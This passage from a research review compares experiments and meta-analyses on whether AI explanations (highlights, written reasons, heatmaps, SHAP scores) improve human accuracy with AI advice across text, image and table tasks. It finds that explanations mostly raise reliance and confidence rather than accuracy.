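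The harm is also better supported than the benefit. The loss on wrong answers is about 2.6 times its standard error, while the gain on right answers is smaller than its standard error and could easily be chance. These estimates are based on the published spread of individual scores and assume groups of equal size.

Matching colours probably led students to check that the numbers in a solution came from the question, rather than whether the model had added them up correctly. The time students saved fits this explanation, since they may have skipped checking steps where the colours matched. In the tutoring experiment, where the text was short and there was no worked solution, GPT-4's highlights had no comparable effect.

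### Longer and more persuasive reasons

If written reasons work partly by persuasion, longer ones might persuade more. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Explanation Makes Sense*. Their 124 participants each classified the political leaning of three short news extracts as left, centre or right and rated their confidence. They then saw GPT-4o's label and could revise their answer and confidence rating. One group saw a one-sentence reason with the label, and the other saw a reason about twice as long, in three bullet points.

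People shown the longer reasons changed 37 of 186 answers (19.9%), compared with 14 of 186 (7.5%) for people shown the shorter ones. When their initial answer differed from GPT-4o's, people switched to its label 42% of the time after a longer reason and 15% of the time after a shorter one.

More switching did not bring people's answers closer to the reference labels, which came from ratings of each publisher's politics. Participants matched 47% of these labels both before and after seeing the AI's advice. The share of matching answers rose from 68% to 76% when GPT-4o agreed with the reference label and fell from 26% to 18% when it disagreed. GPT-4o agreed with the reference label about half the time, so the two changes cancelled out.

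Participants' confidence nevertheless rose from 5.29 to 5.75 out of 7, by about the same amount whether or not GPT-4o agreed with the publisher. Longer reasons did not raise confidence significantly more than shorter ones. Participants' answers also became more alike as they moved towards the same advice.

Wang and colleagues caution that the publisher's politics are only a reference point, because readers can reasonably disagree about a single article. Two trained researchers who labelled the 60 articles independently matched the publisher on 90% and 82% of them. A participant who moved away from the publisher's label was therefore not necessarily wrong.

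The experiment also had no group that saw a label without a reason. GPT-4o produced the short and long reasons in separate runs, so eight of the 60 articles had different labels in the two groups. The difference in switching remained significant without these articles, but its size is uncertain because there were only 51 changed answers.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that did include unexplained advice. Its 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals and made 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw only an AI's recommendation, and some also saw its written reasons. According to an earlier version, Lane's *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), the evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners, the proposals came from a competition on global health equity, and the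 advice came from GPT-4.

Written reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendation, but their decisions were no better than those of evaluators who saw the recommendation alone. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when rejecting a proposal. Agreement depended on how persuasive the reasons were and how consistent they were across the criteria, so evaluators may have taken coherence as a sign of correctness. Lane and colleagues also report signs that written reasons led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

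Accounts of this experiment differ on whether explained advice was better than no advice. According to the 2025 abstract, both groups with AI outperformed people working alone. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* quotes the researchers as saying that unexplained recommendations improved decisions and explained ones did not. In both accounts, adding reasons increased agreement with the AI without improving decisions.

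Another experiment varied how persuasive the written reasons were. According to the abstract reproduced by ScienceToStartup, a website that summarises research papers, the reasons made no meaningful difference to accuracy compared with a prediction alone. They did increase people's reliance on both right and wrong predictions. Exploratory analyses suggested that more persuasive reasons may also have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

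### Showing the two leading answers

Giving people an alternative might make them less likely to accept the model's first answer. Bansal and colleagues had shown people highlights for both labels on beer and book reviews, but this did not improve accuracy. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a language model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

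The model was GPT-5-mini, and the questions covered specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and the detection of deception. The researchers used this display only for questions on which the model was least confident. On 122 such questions, human accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with the two answers. The model alone scored 37.7%, which is lower than people with the two answers by less than one question.

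People improved by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly (p = 0.006), but their 5.3-point improvement on questions it had answered wrongly was not significant (p = 0.21). Most of the gain therefore came from adopting the model's right answers, and the experiment gives little evidence that people became better at correcting its wrong ones.

Participants tended to settle on the model's first answer and discount the second, even when the first was wrong and the second was right. Xu and colleagues found that the suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people something specific to look for in a long text. On tedious questions, people sometimes used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut. The study had no group that saw only the first answer, so it can't show whether adding a second one reduced overreliance.

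The model's confidence was also less useful than the beer-review classifier's for deciding when people should overrule it. GPT-5-mini's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, and on the deception questions it distinguished them no better than chance. Across a larger set of 952 questions, the best rule for choosing between the model's answer and people's unaided answers reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the model alone.

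## Effects in text compared with images and tables

LIME and SHAP can score the regions of an image or the entries in a table as well as the words in a text. The software then colours those regions or draws a bar beside each entry. People may read these displays differently from highlighted text, so the results for text may not apply to images or tables.

As with text, a fair comparison tests AI advice with an explanation against the same advice without one. It also requires measuring how accurate people and the AI are on their own, and reporting results separately for correct and incorrect advice. Few experiments outside text meet all these conditions.

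### A text task and a table task in one study

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) studied 26 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning. Half guessed professions from short biographies, and the other half used a table of nine facts, such as age, occupation and weekly hours, to decide whether someone earned more than $50,000.

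Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again while thinking aloud, this time with the AI's prediction and an explanation. For eight cases, the explanation came from LIME, shown as coloured words in the biographies and as a bar chart beside the table. For the other eight, participants saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's predictions and the true answers. The AI was right on ten of the 16 cases.

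The table gives human accuracy, calculated from the published counts.

| | Table, AI right | Table, AI wrong | Text, AI right | Text, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | 41% | 68% | 47% |
| Prediction and LIME | 86% | 18% | 89% | 23% |
| Prediction and similar cases | 91% | 38% | 85% | 49% |

When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 23 points lower with LIME displays in the table task and 24 points lower in the text task. Gains when the AI was right offset these losses, so overall accuracy did not change significantly in either task. People who were shown similar cases instead kept roughly their unaided accuracy when the AI was wrong. Their overall accuracy was about 71% in both tasks, compared with 62.5% for the AI and about 60% for people alone.

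The similar cases worked partly by warning people that the AI might be wrong. The AI had misclassified both of them in 23 of the 78 judgements where its prediction was wrong, and in none of the 130 where it was right. People gave the right answer in 20 of those 23. The confidence score in the beer-review experiment also indicated when the AI might fail, but LIME's weights rarely did.

No group saw the prediction without an explanation, so the losses with LIME may have come from the wrong predictions themselves. The samples are also small, and Chen and colleagues advise caution with their significance tests. They did not intend to compare the two tasks directly, and the tasks differed in much more than material. Examples also do not always do better than marked features. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples did worse, and in the 2019 hotel experiment, similar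 reviews raised accuracy slightly less than a heatmap did.

Liu and colleagues had also used text and tables in one design, again without a group that saw only predictions, so their results include the effect of the predictions. On long biographies, people who saw predictions and highlights were about 9 to 10 points more accurate than people who saw neither. In the two tasks about defendants, the difference ranged from −3 to +1 points.

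### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included groups that saw only a prediction. In its visual task, people worked out the rule behind a grid of shapes and picked the missing panel from eight options.

The program made the heatmaps for these puzzles by blacking out one small square of the picture at a time and recording how much the model's score for its answer changed. This is similar to deleting one word at a time from a text. Areas with larger changes got stronger colours.

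In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a heatmap or a written reason from a language model. They could revise their answer at each step. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

The researchers also analyzed correct and incorrect AI advice separately. When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy was 33.7% both before and after they saw the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a difference well within the range of chance. These figures combine heatmaps and written reasons.

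A second experiment divided 100 students into five groups of 20. One group had no help and solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The other four had help from an AI that was right on six of ten puzzles, each with a different display, including one with heatmaps. These four groups solved between 53.5% and 60.5% and did not differ significantly from each other. With groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also chose puzzles separately for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%, so differences between the puzzles could have hidden an effect of the display or created a false one.

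On law-school questions, the results were very different. Eighty students answered ten questions each with predictions from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six.

| What students saw | Accuracy | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With ChatGPT-5's reasons | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| With expert-written reasons | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
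| With a probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students who saw ChatGPT-5's reasons followed more of its right answers, corrected more of its wrong ones, and were more accurate than the model alone. This is one of the strongest results for any explanation of a text task. It conflicts with the 2021 law-school experiment, whose expert arguments Cohen and colleagues reused. The results may differ because their prompt asked ChatGPT-5 to discuss every answer option, which may have given students reasons to reject its choice.

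The result needs replication before anyone relies on it. Each group had only 20 students, and the paper prints identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of wrong answers, so one set may be a copying error. The study also didn't test highlights on the law-school questions, so it can't show whether highlighting parts of a text works better than highlighting parts of a picture.

### What the pooled studies compared

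A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. To put them on one scale, it usually divides the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread of individual scores, which gives the standardized mean difference (SMD). If individual accuracies typically vary by 10 percentage points around the average, an SMD of 0.1 means the groups' average accuracies differ by one percentage point.

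*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments from nine articles and reported that AI support with explanations helped more with text than with tables. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of the field, repeats this as a finding that explainable AI is more effective on text, but the meta-analysis compared people who had both AI support and explanations with people who had no help.

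| Contrast | Material | Comparisons | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no help | Text | 23 | 0.72 | 0.50 to 0.93 |
| Explained advice against no help | Tables | 8 | 0.01 | −0.24 to 0.26 |
| Explained against unexplained advice | All | 11 | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |

The first two rows show the combined effect of the advice and the explanation. Three of the 23 text comparisons gave people a confidence score but no explanation, and Schemmer and colleagues counted the score as an explanation. Fourteen of the 23, including those three, came from the 2021 study of beer reviews, book reviews and law-school questions.

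The average for tables depends even more on a few tasks. Seven of the eight comparisons asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release. The eighth, about income, had an SMD of 0.78, slightly above the average for text. The gap between the averages for text (0.72) and tables (0.01) may therefore be due more to the crime prediction tasks than to the table format.

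The last row is the fair comparison, but Schemmer and colleagues did not break it down by material. Averaging their published estimates with the weights they used gives −0.03 for text, 0.08 for tables and 0.20 for images. Text no longer has an advantage, but these numbers can't support a new ranking either, because the text figure comes from three versions of the toxicity experiment and the image figure comes from two experiments, one of which tested a confidence score.

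A larger meta-analysis suggests that the average effect is small. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 68 comparisons of explained and unexplained advice, with about 7,700 participants. The standardized mean difference was 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. This is a gain of about one percentage point or less if individual scores vary as much as in the 2022 data, where the spreads were roughly 5 to 12 points.

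Even this estimate may be too high. The SMD was 0.05 and not significant in the studies that Haag rated as having a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in the high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall SMD was 0.07 and its interval included zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference by itself.

Two other meta-analyses tested for complementary performance by comparing people who use AI with the better of the person or the AI alone. Both found that people with AI do worse on average. The SMD was −0.23 (interval −0.39 to −0.07) in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) and −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents find the studies and extract their results under a preregistered protocol. Neither figure isolates the effect of explanations.

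### Images and tables beside the text results

In a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people judged from photographs whether a meal's fat content exceeded a threshold. Their accuracy was 46.5% without help, 68% with AI advice and 74% when examples or rules accompanied the advice, according to the data in Schemmer and colleagues' meta-analysis. The confidence interval for the gain from 68% to 74% just includes zero.

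*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a benefit in a more practical task, inspecting electronic products for defects. Non-experts were more often right when they called a product defective with explainable AI than with unexplained AI. They took about the same time per image, 4.5 seconds with explanations and 4.6 without. The AI alone found 92.9% of the defects, so the improvement could have come simply from people following it more closely.

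*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan et al., 2020) tested the same kind of explanation on two tasks that used tables, predicting income and predicting reoffending. Each explanation was a rule that named a few table entries, and changing the other entries would not affect the AI's prediction. In the 2022 meta-analysis, accuracy with the rules was 3 points higher than with advice alone for income, but 3.9 points lower for reoffending.

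An experiment with car prices is the most similar to the highlight studies. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. About half of them saw SHAP scores for a few features alongside the AI's advice. The classifier was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data to make half of its advice wrong.

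Participants with explanations corrected an average of 0.64 wrong first answers after right advice, compared with 0.56 for those without. They also abandoned an average of 1.14 right answers after wrong advice, compared with 0.85. Together, the two differences lower accuracy by about 1.8 points, but neither is statistically significant. The averages are calculated from the published correlations.

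Matschak and colleagues emphasize that people who found the AI more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes were associated with following more wrong advice. Because participants gave these ratings after the task, random assignment to explanations doesn't establish that transparency caused the attitudes, or that the attitudes caused the errors.

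The next table shows these results alongside those of five text experiments. For beer reviews, both groups received a confidence score with the advice. A dash means the figure is not available.

| Material and task | Added to the advice | AI alone | Advice only | With addition | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: hotel reviews (2019) | Heatmap | 87% | 61.9% | 72.5% | +10.6 |
| Text: tutors' praise | Highlights | 80% | 72.3% | 73.5% | +1.2 |
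| Text: toxic comments | Highlights | 37.5% | 52.5% | 52.4% | −0.1 |
| Text: news items | Highlights | 60% | 70.6% | 70.0% | −0.6 |
| Text: beer reviews | Highlights | 84% | 89% | 88% | −1 |
| Images: fat in meals | Examples or rules | 75% | 68% | 74% | +6 |
| Images: visual puzzles | Heatmap | 60% | 53.5–60.5% | 53.5–60.5% | Not significant |
| Tables: income | Rules | – | 70.0% | 73.0% | +3.0 |
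| Tables: reoffending | Rules | – | 63.9% | 60.0% | −3.9 |
| Tables: car prices | SHAP scores | 50% | – | – | About −1.8 |

The effect of explanations varies as much within text, images or tables as between them. The accuracy gap between the AI and people who see only its advice is a better guide to how much explanations help. Explanations brought the largest gains on hotel reviews and meals, where people with advice alone were 25 and 7 points less accurate than the AI, respectively. On toxic comments, news items and beer reviews, people with advice alone were already more accurate than the AI, and highlights changed accuracy by a point or less.

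One would expect this if explanations mainly persuade people to follow the machine. Tutors' praise fits less well, because the machine led the advice-only group by nearly 8 points but the gain from explanations was only 1.2. Part of the pattern may also be due to chance. If the advice-only group happens to score badly, both the machine's lead over it and the apparent gain from explanations will look larger.

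### Why the material might still matter

None of these experiments presented the same facts as both a paragraph and a table, so explanations based on the type of material are largely conjecture. But the comments Chen and colleagues recorded offer some clues.

Highlights are part of the text a person has to read, whereas a bar chart is separate from its table. One participant reported scanning the pink and blue words instead of reading the biography, and another said the highlights made them "think less". Single words are easy to read, but highlighting a word can separate it from the context that gives it meaning. In one biography of an adjunct clinical lecturer, the display highlighted "university" but not "adjunct". A participant noticed the omission and concluded that "professor" was the wrong answer, but someone who looked only at the highlighted words would have missed the clue.

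A coloured region in an image shows which part affected the model's classification, but not necessarily which feature of that part mattered. A patch on an animal's side could matter for its colour, texture or outline. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) address this in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* by linking each marked region to a similar region in a training image. When a classifier mislabels a zebra as a fence, for example, the display can link the grass and blue background to pictures of fences. In their user study, this helped people judge how likely an ambiguous classification was to be correct, while similar images without marked regions did not. The study measured how correct people thought the classifications were, so it doesn't show whether their own decisions would improve.

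The form of an explanation may also need to suit the task. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons helped with law-school questions because both are verbal, whereas students solving visual puzzles have to translate sentences back into shapes. This is plausible, but the two tasks also involved different AI models, and the quality of the reasons may have differed.

People can read every entry in a table of nine, so a display has little to point out. LIME's bars add a weight for each entry, and few people know how much age should count compared with education in predicting income. Some of Chen and colleagues' participants still objected to particular weights. In four of 48 cases in the income task, people shown the bars abandoned a correct answer that the AI had confirmed, mainly because they disagreed with something in the explanation. People shown similar examples instead of bars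 did so in none of 47 cases.
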